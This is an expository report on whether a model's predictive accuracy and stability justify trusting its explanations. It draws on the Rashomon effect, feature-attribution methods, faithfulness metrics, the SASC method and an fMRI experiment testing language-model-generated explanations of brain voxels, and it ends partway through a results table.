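# Does a Model's Predictive Power and Stability Tell Us How Accurate Its Explanations Are?

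## Prediction, stability and explanation: the terms of the question

Machine-learning models now predict many things that scientists also want to understand, from protein folding to human brain activity. A trained model is usually a very long list of numbers that nobody can read, so researchers often describe in words what the model responds to and then treat that description as a finding about the world. Such a short description is an explanation (many papers write "interpretation"). Researchers commonly believe an explanation because the model predicts data it was not trained on and because models built differently give similar results.

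In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, for example, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied people listening to stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. For each voxel, the smallest unit of brain volume the scan measures, they fitted an encoding model, which predicts the voxel's response from the words the person hears. They then searched for the phrases for which the model predicted the highest responses and had a language model summarize them. For some voxels the summary was "food preparation".

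There are several reasons to doubt that two-word explanation. The encoding model may predict the voxel badly, in which case describing the model tells us little about the voxel. Or the model may predict well but the explanation may misdescribe it, perhaps because what the top phrases have in common is kitchens, hands or instructions. A different model of the same voxel that predicts equally well might have led to a different explanation. Even an explanation that fits every good model could be wrong about the brain, since stories that mention cooking also tend to mention homes and families.

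### Unseen data, model variants and the Rashomon effect

To build a model, a researcher splits the data into training data and held-out data (or test data). The researcher uses the training data to fit the model, that is, to set its internal numbers, and then compares the model's predictions with the actual outcomes in the held-out data. The split matters because a flexible model can memorise its training data, including the noise, and score perfectly on them without learning anything that applies to new data. Predictive power is how well the model does on the held-out data. Depending on the task, researchers measure it by the share of right answers, the size of the error, or the correlation between predicted and actual values. When data are scarce, they use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into blocks, train on all but one, test on the block left out, and repeat until they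 have tested on every block.

Some held-out data test a model more strictly than others. *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) separates test data gathered at the same time and under the same conditions as the training data from test data gathered elsewhere, such as from a new cell line or the residents of another city. Most reported scores are for the first kind. A good score there shows that a relationship holds within the sample, but only test data from elsewhere bear on whether it will hold in new conditions.

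A model variant is another model for the same task, with a different random seed (the arbitrary numbers from which training starts), data sample, architecture or set of input features. Stability is how little a result, either a prediction or an explanation, changes from one reasonable variant to the next. Predictions can be stable when explanations are not, because two models may agree on nearly every prediction and still rely on different inputs.

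The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) called this situation the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses to one incident report the same facts but tell very different stories. In his example, a researcher has 30 variables and wants the best equation that uses five of them. There are about 140,000 candidates, and usually many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. In the three such equations that Breiman wrote out as an illustration, only one variable appears more than once and none appears in all three, so each gives a different picture of which variables matter. Decision trees and neural networks show the same effect. When Breiman removed a random 2 to 3% of the training data, a decision tree could change shape considerably with almost no change in its test error. A small neural network, trained 100 times on simple data from different random starting weights, reached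 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

A Rashomon set collects all the models that are nearly as good as the best one. In symbols,

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, h \in H : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $H$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the expected error on new data, $h^*$ is the best model in the class and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that the researcher picks. Nobody can observe the expected error directly, so in practice, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) sets out, a test set supplies an estimate of it. Nor can anyone usually list the whole set. According to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), finding every member is computationally infeasible, and researchers make do with a sample. There are exceptions for simple kinds of model: Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good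 Models*, describe an algorithm that finds every good decision tree of limited size for a dataset. For neural networks no such census exists, so a report that "the models agree" means that the handful somebody trained agree.

### Models readable by design and models explained afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) cites a model that estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat. It is a short list of if-then rules, fitted to the records of 12,586 patients, that a doctor can follow by eye. Murdoch and colleagues call this model-based interpretability. With a large neural network, the reader has to extract a description by some other means after training. They call this post hoc interpretability, and "food preparation" is an explanation of this kind.

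The best-known post hoc methods are feature attributions, which give each input feature a numerical score for its contribution to a prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP scores a feature by how much adding it changes one prediction, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many small changes to one input and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, so the linear model's weights hold only near that input.

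Any post hoc explanation leaves something out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. For decisions about bail or medical care, Rudin advises using readable models from the start and reports that on tables of meaningful variables they usually predict about as well as opaque ones. Breiman had thought that more accurate models were generally less simple. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, responds with Breiman's own Rashomon effect, arguing that when outcomes are noisy and many different models do equally well, some of them are likely to be simple. The argument is weaker for images and language, where Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate. Encoding models built on language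 models are similarly unreadable, so explaining them in words requires a post hoc method.

### Predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance

Murdoch and colleagues proposed a framework for judging explanations of either kind by predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance. They tie each criterion to a stage of the work.

Predictive accuracy can fail at the modelling stage, when a model poorly approximates the relationships in the data. Whatever a researcher extracts from such a model is unlikely to be right, however careful the extraction. Murdoch and colleagues consider an average score insufficient and also want to know whether errors are concentrated in one class of cases, and whether the model stays much the same after training on a slightly smaller sample.

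Descriptive accuracy, also called faithfulness, is the degree to which an explanation captures what the model has learned. It can fail after training, when somebody analyses the finished model. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, which might use age and criminal history but never race. Because race correlates with both in the data, an explanation that cites race could reproduce most of the model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Descriptive accuracy is also much harder to measure than predictive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues complain that researchers often rely on a few hand-picked explanations that look reasonable. Simulation is a partial remedy. Researchers invent a process, generate data from it, train a model until its predictions are nearly perfect, and check whether the explanation recovers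 the process.

An explanation is relevant if it gives a particular group of people insight into the problem they chose, so a patient, a doctor and a statistician may each need a different explanation of the same model. A researcher can undermine relevance at the start by choosing the wrong question or audience, and may not notice the mistake until somebody tries to use the answer.

Data collection comes before both of these accuracies, and it can make an explanation misleading even when both are high. Murdoch and colleagues recount a study of 14,199 pneumonia patients in which a readable model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real in the records because asthma patients had received aggressive care and survived more often as a result. Held-out records from the same collection would have shown the same pattern. A hospital that took it as a fact about asthma would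 have given those patients lower priority for care. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a cruder case, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training messages, nearly all of them in the atheism class.

When either kind of accuracy is not very high, Murdoch and colleagues recommend outside validation, such as a further experiment. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) repeats the advice and describes predictive accuracy as the most common form of reality check. The asthma and newsgroup cases suggest that the advice is too narrow. In the newsgroup case, the held-out score was high and would itself have misled people.

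### Predictability, computability and stability

Yu and Kumbier's framework is broader, with principles for a whole data analysis. The statistician Bin Yu co-wrote both frameworks and the fMRI study, which is why the three share a vocabulary. Predictability means that a model must pass a test against reality, normally on held-out data, before anyone draws conclusions from it. Computability means that the analysis must be feasible on the available computers. For example, a few thousand genes have too many possible interactions to search exhaustively, so a researcher has to restrict the search and should record why. Stability, which Yu and Kumbier call "a prerequisite for knowledge", means that conclusions should survive reasonable changes to the data, the model and the analyst's choices.

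Prediction and stability become checks to pass in a fixed order. The researcher first states the problem, and with it the result whose stability is at stake, such as a list of important variables. Next comes prediction screening, which keeps only the models whose error falls below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\Lambda^* = \{\, \lambda \in \Lambda : \ell(h^{(\lambda)}, x, y) < \tau \,\}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the collection of candidate models, $h^{(\lambda)}$ is the prediction function that candidate $\lambda$ yields, and $\ell$ measures its error on inputs $x$ with true outcomes $y$. The threshold might be an accepted baseline in the field, or a score close to that of the most accurate candidate. The researcher then computes the result for every model that meets the threshold, on many altered versions of the data, and reports how much it varies. If the accurate models give different results, the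 researcher can interpret only what those results have in common. For the voxel, the researcher would discard encoding models that predict poorly, derive a phrase from each of the rest, and keep "food preparation" only if it appeared repeatedly.

Neither check can replace the other. A model that returned the same number for every input would be perfectly stable but worthless, while a single accurate model may be one of Breiman's 32. A study of brain cells in macaque monkeys used both checks. It fitted eighteen models that predicted how a cell responds to pictures, then looked for a consensus image across all eighteen of what excites the cell, on the grounds that an image that changes with the choice of model probably means little.

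The weak point is the word "reasonable", because somebody has to decide which changes to the data and the model qualify. Agreement among eighteen near-copies of one model would prove little. Yu and Kumbier concede that the choice is subjective and ask researchers to defend it in writing so that others can dispute it. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) keeps the same principles and recommends stability checks as often as resources allow.

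### Two positions on what good prediction licenses

On one view, a model that predicts well and stably has captured a real pattern, so a description of the model is informative. A pattern that appears in the training sample by chance will fail on held-out data, and a quirk of one random seed or architecture will disappear in the next variant. Whatever survives probably comes from the process that produced the data. Breiman, although he named the Rashomon effect, argued for the part of this view about prediction, using the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting survival for every patient gives an error of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reduced that only to 17.4%, and it singled out variables 7 and 11. A random forest, which takes a vote among many randomised decision trees, reached 12.3% and singled out variables 12 and 17. Either of those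 variables alone gave the forest an error of 14.3%, whereas logistic regression using only 7 and 11 did worse than always predicting survival. Breiman concluded that more accurate models tend to give more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data. Antonello and colleagues extend the claim to stability and to explanations in words.

The opposing view holds that many different models predict equally well, so describing the one a researcher happened to train establishes little. Even in the hepatitis case, variables 12 and 17 correlate so closely that each can stand in for the other, and accuracy cannot show which of them matters. Rudin and colleagues report a similar ambiguity in loan data, where models of similar accuracy relied on different variables. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) argues that models did not come to work more like nature as they copied its outputs more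 closely. The last decade's gains came from enormous networks that often solve the task by shortcuts no person would use. With 39 colleagues, D'Amour had trained sets of networks that mostly differed only in their random seed. Their test scores were nearly identical, but their performance on blurred images or images from a new type of medical camera varied far more, sometimes ten times as much. Averaging the models together may not solve the problem, because there may be many equally good averages as well, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out. Antonello and colleagues partly agree. They hold that a model must be predictive and stable to yield useful hypotheses, but accept that other encoding models could have produced different, equally valid explanations of the same voxel.

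## What an explanation can be accurate about

The explanation "food preparation" can be right or wrong about both the encoding model and the voxel, the spot in the brain whose response the model predicts. It is descriptively accurate if text about cooking makes the model predict a high response. Explanatory accuracy is how well an explanation's predictions come true in the system that the model predicts, so here it depends on whether the voxel's response rises when a person in the scanner hears about cooking.

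A phrase can describe the model accurately and still be wrong about the voxel. It can also misdescribe a poor model but be true of the voxel, for instance because whoever wrote it already knew what that part of the brain does.

Formal definitions of faithfulness show how little the first kind of accuracy has to do with the world. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, break it into two probabilities. Their example is a classifier that names the landscape in a photograph and gives a reason such as "contains a zebra". Consistency is the chance that another picture with the same stated reason gets the same label. Sufficiency is the chance that another picture to which the reason applies gets the same label, even if the system states a different reason for it. For an input $x$ with explanation $e(x)$ and predicted label $f(x)$,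 and another input $x'$ drawn at random,

$$m^c(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x') = e(x)\big), \qquad m^s(x) = \Pr\big(f(x') = f(x) \,\big|\, e(x) \text{ applies to } x'\big)$$

Neither formula includes the correct label, so a classifier that labelled every zebra picture "rainforest" and always gave the zebra as its reason would score perfectly on both. Both probabilities also depend on where $x'$ comes from. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials if the recogniser is used in North America, but not if it is used in Australia. So even a claim about the model alone holds only for a certain range of inputs.

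### From a description of the model to a claim about the world

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the two aims model audit and scientific inference. They observe that scientists interpreting models of crop yield, personality or seasonal rainfall usually know they are describing a model, but often imply that the description also holds for the crops, people or weather.

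The step was less risky with older kinds of model. In their running example, a researcher uses a straight line to predict Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese. The slope is 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. Because the researcher put the slope into the model to represent the association between the two subjects, interpreting the model also means interpreting the phenomenon, provided the straight line is a good approximation. The researcher then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available information about the pupils. The network predicts much better, reducing the mean squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but no single weight in it corresponds to anything about pupils.

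Freiesleben and colleagues still think that scientists can learn about the world from such a network. They would use the whole network, rather than its individual weights, to estimate a stated property of the data and the uncertainty of that estimate. One such property is the expected mathematics grade of pupils with a given grade in Portuguese. The result is an association, and interpreting it as a causal effect requires further assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes confusing feature attributions with causal effects as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

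With SHAP, the analyst has to choose between the model and the data when setting up the calculation. SHAP adds features to a prediction one at a time, so the analyst must decide what to do about those not yet added. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known features. The observational version fills them in with values that usually accompany the known ones. If $S$ is the set of known features, the two versions compute

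$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)], \qquad v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

where $do$ means setting the features by hand, which breaks their correlation with the rest.

The difference can change the conclusion. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. Observational SHAP gave it some importance because it correlates with features that the model does use. The second result is false as a description of the model, but it is a sensible answer to the question of which measurements carry information about the outcome.

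Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know about the lender's model. When the researchers trained a model of loan default and changed each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, the predicted risk fell much further if the ranking came from the interventional version. A cancer biologist wants to know about the genes, whichever model is used. To test this case, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational version found more of the 40. The simulated response was a simple sum of gene activities plus noise, so the method may do less well on real drug responses. Still, the reversal shows that a method can do better on one kind of accuracy because it does worse on the other. In an extreme case, *ExplainerPFN* (2026)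 estimates feature importance from the data and the predictions with no access to the model, so its results can be true only to the data.

### SASC: one score for the model, another for the brain

Explanations in words raise the same problem. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) measured both kinds of accuracy for the same explanations in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*. They introduced Summarize and Score (SASC), a method for explaining a text module, which is any function that takes in text and returns one number. An encoding model for a single voxel and a single unit inside a language model are both text modules. SASC uses only the module's inputs and outputs.

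In the first step, SASC runs every three-word phrase from a large body of text through the module and keeps the 50 that produce the highest output. It then gives a random 30 of these to a separate language model (GPT-3 in this study), which generates five candidate explanations of what they have in common. For example, SASC produced the explanation "food preparation" from phrases such as "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake".

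The second step tests the candidates. For each one, the language model writes ten short texts that fit the explanation and ten that do not, and SASC runs all twenty through the module. The explanation score is the difference between the average outputs:

$$\text{explanation score} = \mathbb{E}[f(\text{Text}^+) - f(\text{Text}^-)]$$

The score is measured in units of $\sigma_f$, the standard deviation of the module's output over the original phrases. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score. The reported score is probably a little too high, because it comes from the same texts SASC used to choose the candidate.

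Singh and colleagues tested whether SASC recovers the right answer when there is one. They built 54 artificial modules, each of which responds to text close in meaning to a hidden phrase such as "sports". SASC recovered the hidden phrase, or an equivalent, 88% of the time, compared with 75% without the scoring step. When they added heavy noise to the modules' outputs, or drew the phrases from an unrelated body of text, the success rate fell to about two-thirds. Some wrong answers were close, but for "ungrammatical" SASC returned only "language". Explanations with higher scores were more often correct, which is good evidence that the score tracks descriptive accuracy. The test favoured SASC in one respect, because each artificial module had a single phrase to find. A module fitted to a voxel may respond to several unrelated things, and SASC describes only what it responds to most strongly.

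Singh and colleagues then applied SASC to encoding models of three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. They chose 1,500 voxels that the models predicted well and that differed in what they responded to. The explanation score measures how many standard deviations higher a module's output is for text written to fit the explanation than for unrelated text. The mean score was 1.27$\sigma_f$, with a standard error of 0.029. This result applies only to the fitted modules, because nobody had listened to the new text in a scanner.

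In an appendix, Singh and colleagues compare the same explanations with recorded brain responses. For each moment of the held-out stories, they measured how close in meaning the explanation was to the words the person had just heard, then computed the rank correlation between that closeness and the voxel's response. The mean correlation was 0.033, with a standard error of 0.002. This is very weak, but it is more than 15 standard errors above zero, so the explanations contain some information about the voxels.

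The two figures are in different units, and the second test was much harder. The held-out data came from only three stories, in which a topic like food preparation might hardly come up, whereas the first test used text written around the topic. Closeness in meaning is also a crude way to predict the response to a phrase. Singh and colleagues expected a low value for these reasons, and they mention that published correlations for predicting voxels from language are often between 0.01 and 0.1. Even so, a reader who saw only the 1.27 would think the study had established far more about the brain than a reader who saw both figures.

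The study's wording makes that mistake easy. Its fMRI section is about explaining "voxel modules", but its abstract describes explanations for the response of individual voxels. Singh and colleagues also found more social themes, such as family and relationships, among the fMRI explanations than among those for the language model BERT, and they suggest the brain and BERT may differ in emphasis. The difference could equally come from the encoding models or the stories. Singh and colleagues do call the explanations hypotheses for follow-up experiments. Antonello and colleagues, whose scanner test uses SASC as its first step, list the 2023 study among those that describe brain regions without such a follow-up.

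Across the 1,500 voxels, the correlation between a module's prediction error and its explanation score was 0.01, so how well a phrase summarised a module did not indicate how well the module predicted the voxel. This suggests that the two kinds of accuracy need separate checks. However, all of these voxels were already well predicted, and a wider range might have shown some relationship.

### How the two accuracies are connected

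Explanatory accuracy depends on descriptive accuracy and on the model's predictive power. If all three are measured as correlations, we can derive the relationship between them from the definition of a correlation alone. The derivation is original to this report.

For a set of passages, let $s$ be the response that the explanation predicts (high for passages about food, low for the rest), $f$ the model's prediction and $y$ the real response. Write $y = f + e$, where $e$ is the model's error, and suppose that $e$ is uncorrelated with both $s$ and $f$. Then $\mathrm{cov}(s,y) = \mathrm{cov}(s,f)$ and $\mathrm{cov}(f,y) = \mathrm{var}(f)$. With $\sigma$ for standard deviation, it follows that

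$$\mathrm{corr}(s,y) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s,f)}{\sigma_s\sigma_y} = \mathrm{corr}(s,f)\,\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_y}, \qquad \mathrm{corr}(f,y) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f\sigma_y} = \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_y}$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{corr}(s,y) = \mathrm{corr}(s,f) \times \mathrm{corr}(f,y)$$

Under this assumption, explanatory accuracy is descriptive accuracy multiplied by predictive power. An explanation that correlates at 0.8 with its model will correlate at 0.72 with the real response if the model correlates at 0.9 with that response, but at only 0.28 if the model correlates at 0.35.

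The product rule also gives a rough idea of where SASC's explanations lost accuracy. The modules' predictions had a mean correlation of 0.35 with the 1,500 voxels. If the rule held, a final correlation of 0.033 would imply a correlation of about 0.09 between the explanation's predictions and the module's predictions on the test stories. On this estimate, the phrase matched the module less well than the module matched the voxel, even though the explanations scored highly on synthetic text. The calculation is only suggestive, because it mixes a rank correlation with an ordinary one and treats averages as values for a single voxel.

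The doubtful part of the assumption is that the model's errors are unrelated to the explanation. Suppose a voxel responds strongly to food and the model has captured only part of the effect. The model will predict too low a response whenever food comes up, and the explanation will do better than the product rule implies. Now suppose the voxel responds to family life, and the model has learned to respond to food because the two occur together in the training stories. The model will predict too high a response to a recipe that doesn't mention family, and the explanation will do worse than the rule implies.

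Without the assumption, the two correlations only set limits. Let $a = \mathrm{corr}(s,f)$ and $b = \mathrm{corr}(f,y)$, and rescale all three variables to mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the other two then splits into a part that follows $f$ and a part that does not:

$$s = af + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u, \qquad y = bf + \sqrt{1-b^2}\,v$$

Here $u$ is whatever the explanation predicts that the model does not, and $v$ is whatever the voxel does that the model misses. Both have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with $f$. Multiplying the two expressions and taking the average gives

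$$\mathrm{corr}(s,y) = ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;\mathrm{corr}(u,v)$$

Since $\mathrm{corr}(u,v)$ can be anything from −1 to 1, $\mathrm{corr}(s,y)$ can lie anywhere within

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

A post on the forum LessWrong, *when is correlation transitive*, proves the same limits for any three variables and shows that real cases can reach both of them. It also proves that the third correlation averages $ab$ when the variables are, in a precise sense, random apart from the two known correlations. A comment under the post adds that the product is therefore a useful estimate only for someone who knows nothing else about how the three variables are related.

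For positive $a$ and $b$, the lower limit is above zero when $ab$ is greater than the square root. Squaring both sides and cancelling $a^2b^2$ reduces this to $a^2 + b^2 > 1$. When $a^2 + b^2$ is less than 1, an explanation can point the wrong way about the brain even if it agrees with the model and the model agrees with the brain.

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.9$, the correlation between explanation and voxel must be between 0.46 and 0.98, so the explanation is at least moderately good. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.35$, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.28 to 0.84, so an equally faithful explanation could be excellent, useless or mildly misleading. At $b = 0.35$, a positive correlation is certain only if $a$ exceeds 0.94.

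Noise in $y$ lowers $b$ even for a perfect model, so a low $b$ does not always mean the model is poor. Part of an fMRI signal, for example, comes from background brain activity, blood circulation and the scanner, and cannot be predicted from the stimulus. Benjamini and Yu (2013), in *The Shuffle Estimator for Explainable Variance in fMRI Experiments*, define the explainable variance $\omega^2$ as the share of the variance in the measured responses that comes from the stimulus. They prove that even predicting the true mean response to every stimulus would give an expected squared correlation of only about $\omega^2$. They estimated $\omega^2$ for 1,250 voxels in the primary visual cortex of a person looking at photographs, and the estimates correlated at 0.9 with how well an existing model predicted each voxel. Nearly all the voxels that the model could hardly predict had little explainable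 variance, so noise was a likelier cause of the poor predictions than the model.

The limits also depend on whether a low $b$ comes from measurement noise or from the model's own failures, because the noise is unrelated to the explanation. Suppose only a quarter of a voxel's variance is explainable, so $\omega = 0.5$. A model that correlates at 0.35 with the measured response then correlates at $0.35/0.5 = 0.7$ with the noise-free response. For an explanation with $a = 0.8$, the correlation with the noise-free response must be between 0.13 and 0.99, so it must be positive. If the voxel had no noise and the model was missing most of what drives it, the range would remain −0.28 to 0.84. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a researcher reports a predictive correlation without an estimate of the noise.

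### Scoring explanations against a fixed answer

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and judge a description of a model by facts about the data. Some test explanation methods on datasets where they know which features determine the label, and give an explanation a lower score if it names other features. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects that a model can reach 100% accuracy on such a dataset by learning some other association. A faithful explanation would report that association and get a lower score.

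Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, develop this objection for a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict about equally well. They note that evaluators often approve an explanation of an image model if it highlights the object in the picture, whether or not the model used those pixels. If evaluators use one "true" explanation for every model in the set, the best-scoring method is the one that gives the same explanation for all of them. Rawal and colleagues instead propose a principle of model relativism, under which an evaluation should reward different explanations for two models that reach similar predictions by different means.

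Their worked example is a linear model with two features, whose coefficients are 0.7 and 0.3. A common practice is to treat the coefficients as the true explanation. Six standard metrics compare an explanation with them, but the scores depend only on which features rank highest, in what order and with what sign. Any explanation that gives both features positive importance, and the first more than the second, gets full marks. A second model, with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, makes similar predictions, but its first feature has about 1.7 times the weight of the second, compared with about 2.3 times in the first model. Every explanation still gets the same score for both models. For example, an explanation of (0.9, 0.1) gets full marks for both, although it wrongly makes the first feature nine times as important as the second.

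The example weakens the case for metrics based on rank and sign more than the case for reference answers in general, because a metric that compared the sizes of the numbers would easily distinguish the two models. The objection to using a single answer for a whole Rashomon set is stronger, since refining the metric would not help if the answer does not depend on the model.

Rawal and colleagues' alternative, AXE, uses no reference answer. For each input, it takes the features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the most similar cases in the data on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the input. They tested AXE on ten models that relied on race or gender. An adversary had altered each model so that SHAP or LIME would attribute its outputs to a harmless feature. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones for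 all ten. Of two metrics that measure how the output changes when the inputs change, one failed on three of the models and the other on seven.

AXE also has limitations. It depends on which features rank highest but not on how large their scores are, so it too would rate (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) the same for any one model. And because it tests which features predict the model's output in real data, it could reward an explanation that cites a feature the model never uses, such as body mass index in Chen and colleagues' mortality model.

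## An fMRI experiment that tested written explanations

By 2023 SASC had produced phrases for 1,500 voxels, but nobody had scanned people reading new text written from those phrases. Antonello and colleagues ran that experiment and first posted it in October 2024. Their method, generative causal testing, starts with SASC. A language model then writes stories based on the resulting phrases, and the people whose brains the encoding models describe read those stories in the scanner.

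Researchers need the extra scans because the encoding models learn from ordinary stories, which mix topics together. In *Language Models*, Antonello (2026) calls such models correlational and asks researchers to supplement them with experiments that test causes directly.

### Predicting each voxel from a language model

Three people, labelled S01, S02 and S03, had each listened to about 20 hours of stories over 20 scanning sessions. The scanner recorded brain activity every two seconds, which gave about 33,000 measurements per voxel. Antonello and colleagues ran transcripts of the stories through two of Meta's language models, LLaMA and OPT, each with about 30 billion parameters. For each word, they recorded the activations of one inner layer, which are the numbers the layer computes when it processes the word in context. They chose the layers that had predicted brain activity best in earlier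 work.

Blood flow lags several seconds behind the brain activity that causes it. The encoding model for a voxel $v$ therefore predicts the response at time $t$ from the activations 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier:

$$\hat y_v(t) = \sum_{d \in \{2,4,6,8\}} w_{v,d}^{\top}\, x(t-d)$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, lined up with the times of the scans, and $w_{v,d}$ is the list of weights for delay $d$. Regularised linear regression sets the weights by minimising

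$$\sum_t \big(y_v(t) - \hat y_v(t)\big)^2 + \alpha \sum_d \lVert w_{v,d} \rVert^2$$

The first term is the error on the training stories. The second penalises large weights, with strength $\alpha$, so that the model cannot use its thousands of activations to fit noise. Fitting to the brain scans sets only these weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

The held-out data came from three other stories. Each person had heard two of them five times and the third ten times, and averaging the repeats removed some of the noise. The mean correlation between predicted and actual responses over all voxels was 0.132 for LLaMA and 0.128 for OPT. Earlier published models had reached 0.111 on the same data, and a baseline that used only the rate of speech reached about 0.03. The means are low partly because they include voxels that don't respond to language. In many voxels, the correlation was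 above 0.7. With LLaMA, the mean for each person ranged from 0.08 for S01 to 0.17 for S03.

Antonello and colleagues kept only the voxels with a test correlation above 0.15, which were about the best-predicted 40%. From these they sampled 500 voxels per person so that the encoding models' weights differed widely.

### From "food preparation" to a paragraph in the scanner

One of the 500 voxels in S02 was the "food preparation" voxel. Antonello and colleagues got that explanation by applying SASC to the voxel's LLaMA encoding model, this time with sequences of one, two or three words from the stories and with GPT-4 in place of GPT-3.

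The experiment tested only 17 voxels per person, so that the new stories would be about as long as the original ones. To choose them, Antonello and colleagues computed a stability score for each voxel. They ran every word sequence through the voxel's two encoding models, one built on LLaMA and one on OPT, and correlated the two sets of predictions. They kept the 40 voxels with the highest scores and chose 17 of those by hand for the variety of their explanations.

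GPT-4 then wrote the stories one paragraph at a time, with one paragraph for each voxel. The prompt asked it to continue the story with a paragraph about the voxel's phrase and to include several related words, giving examples from the voxel's top word sequences. Each paragraph therefore tests slightly more than the phrase, because it also contains some words for which the encoding model predicts a high response. Before any scanning, a language model checked that each paragraph matched its phrase, and the encoding model checked that it raised the predicted response. GPT-4 wrote eight stories for each person. S01 and S03 each read their best two, and S02, who was also the pilot subject, read the best six.

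The words appeared on a screen at about the speed of conversation. The encoding models were trained on speech, so the test could succeed only if their results carried over from listening to reading. When S02 later heard five of the stories in a synthetic voice, the effect was slightly weaker but still significant. Antonello and colleagues suggest that the artificial voice may have weakened it.

The outcome for each voxel is its driving score. Let $m_{v,j}$ be the average response of voxel $v$ during the paragraphs written for voxel $j$. With $n = 17$ voxels,

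$$d_v = m_{v,v} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne v} m_{v,j}$$

The driving score is the voxel's response to paragraphs on its own topic minus its average response to those on the other sixteen topics, measured in standard deviations of the voxel's response over time. For "food preparation", the encoding model predicted a driving score of 1.61, and the measured score was 0.60. The effect was in the predicted direction but a little over a third of the predicted size.

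The scans also covered the rest of the brain. In S02, text about food preparation activated an area on the underside of the visual cortex, near a region known for its response to faces. Other researchers had recently found that pictures of food activate the same area, and Antonello and colleagues report the first evidence that descriptions of food do too. They also compared the whole pattern of responses to the food paragraphs with the weights of an older, readable encoding model whose features are 985 common words. In the voxels that the older model predicted best, its weights for "cook" correlated with those responses at 0.43. The older model was trained on the natural stories, so the synthetic stories reproduced part of a pattern that also appears when people listen to natural ones.

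### Results for the 51 voxels

Across the three people, 41 of the 51 voxels responded more to their matching paragraphs than to the others. The average driving score was 0.198 standard deviations. Antonello and colleagues tested each person's result with a permutation test, which compares the response to the matching paragraphs with the response to randomly chosen ones. After correction for multiple tests, the p-values were 0.020 for S01, below 0.00001 for S02 and 0.009 for S03.

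Each of these p-values covers all 17 of a person's voxels, so they are good evidence that the phrases as a group were informative, but not that any particular phrase was right. The count of 41 includes every score above zero, however small. If a wrong phrase is as likely to score above zero as below, then about ten of the positive scores were probably due to chance, matching the ten negative ones, and roughly 31 phrases worked. The true number may be higher, because noise can also push a correct phrase's score below zero.

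Noise differed between the three people. S01's head moved by 0.27 mm on average from one scan to the next, compared with about 0.1 mm for the other two, and head movement blurs the signal. S02 read three times as many stories as either of the others, so the averages for S02 are the most precise. The scores for S02 were:

| Explanation | Predicted by the encoding model | Estimated ceiling | Measured |
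|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Communication | 1.33 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Locations | 1.90 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Emotional expression | 1.94 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Moments | 1.84 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Injury/trauma | 1.62 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Directions | 1.97 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Birthdays | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Negativity | 1.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
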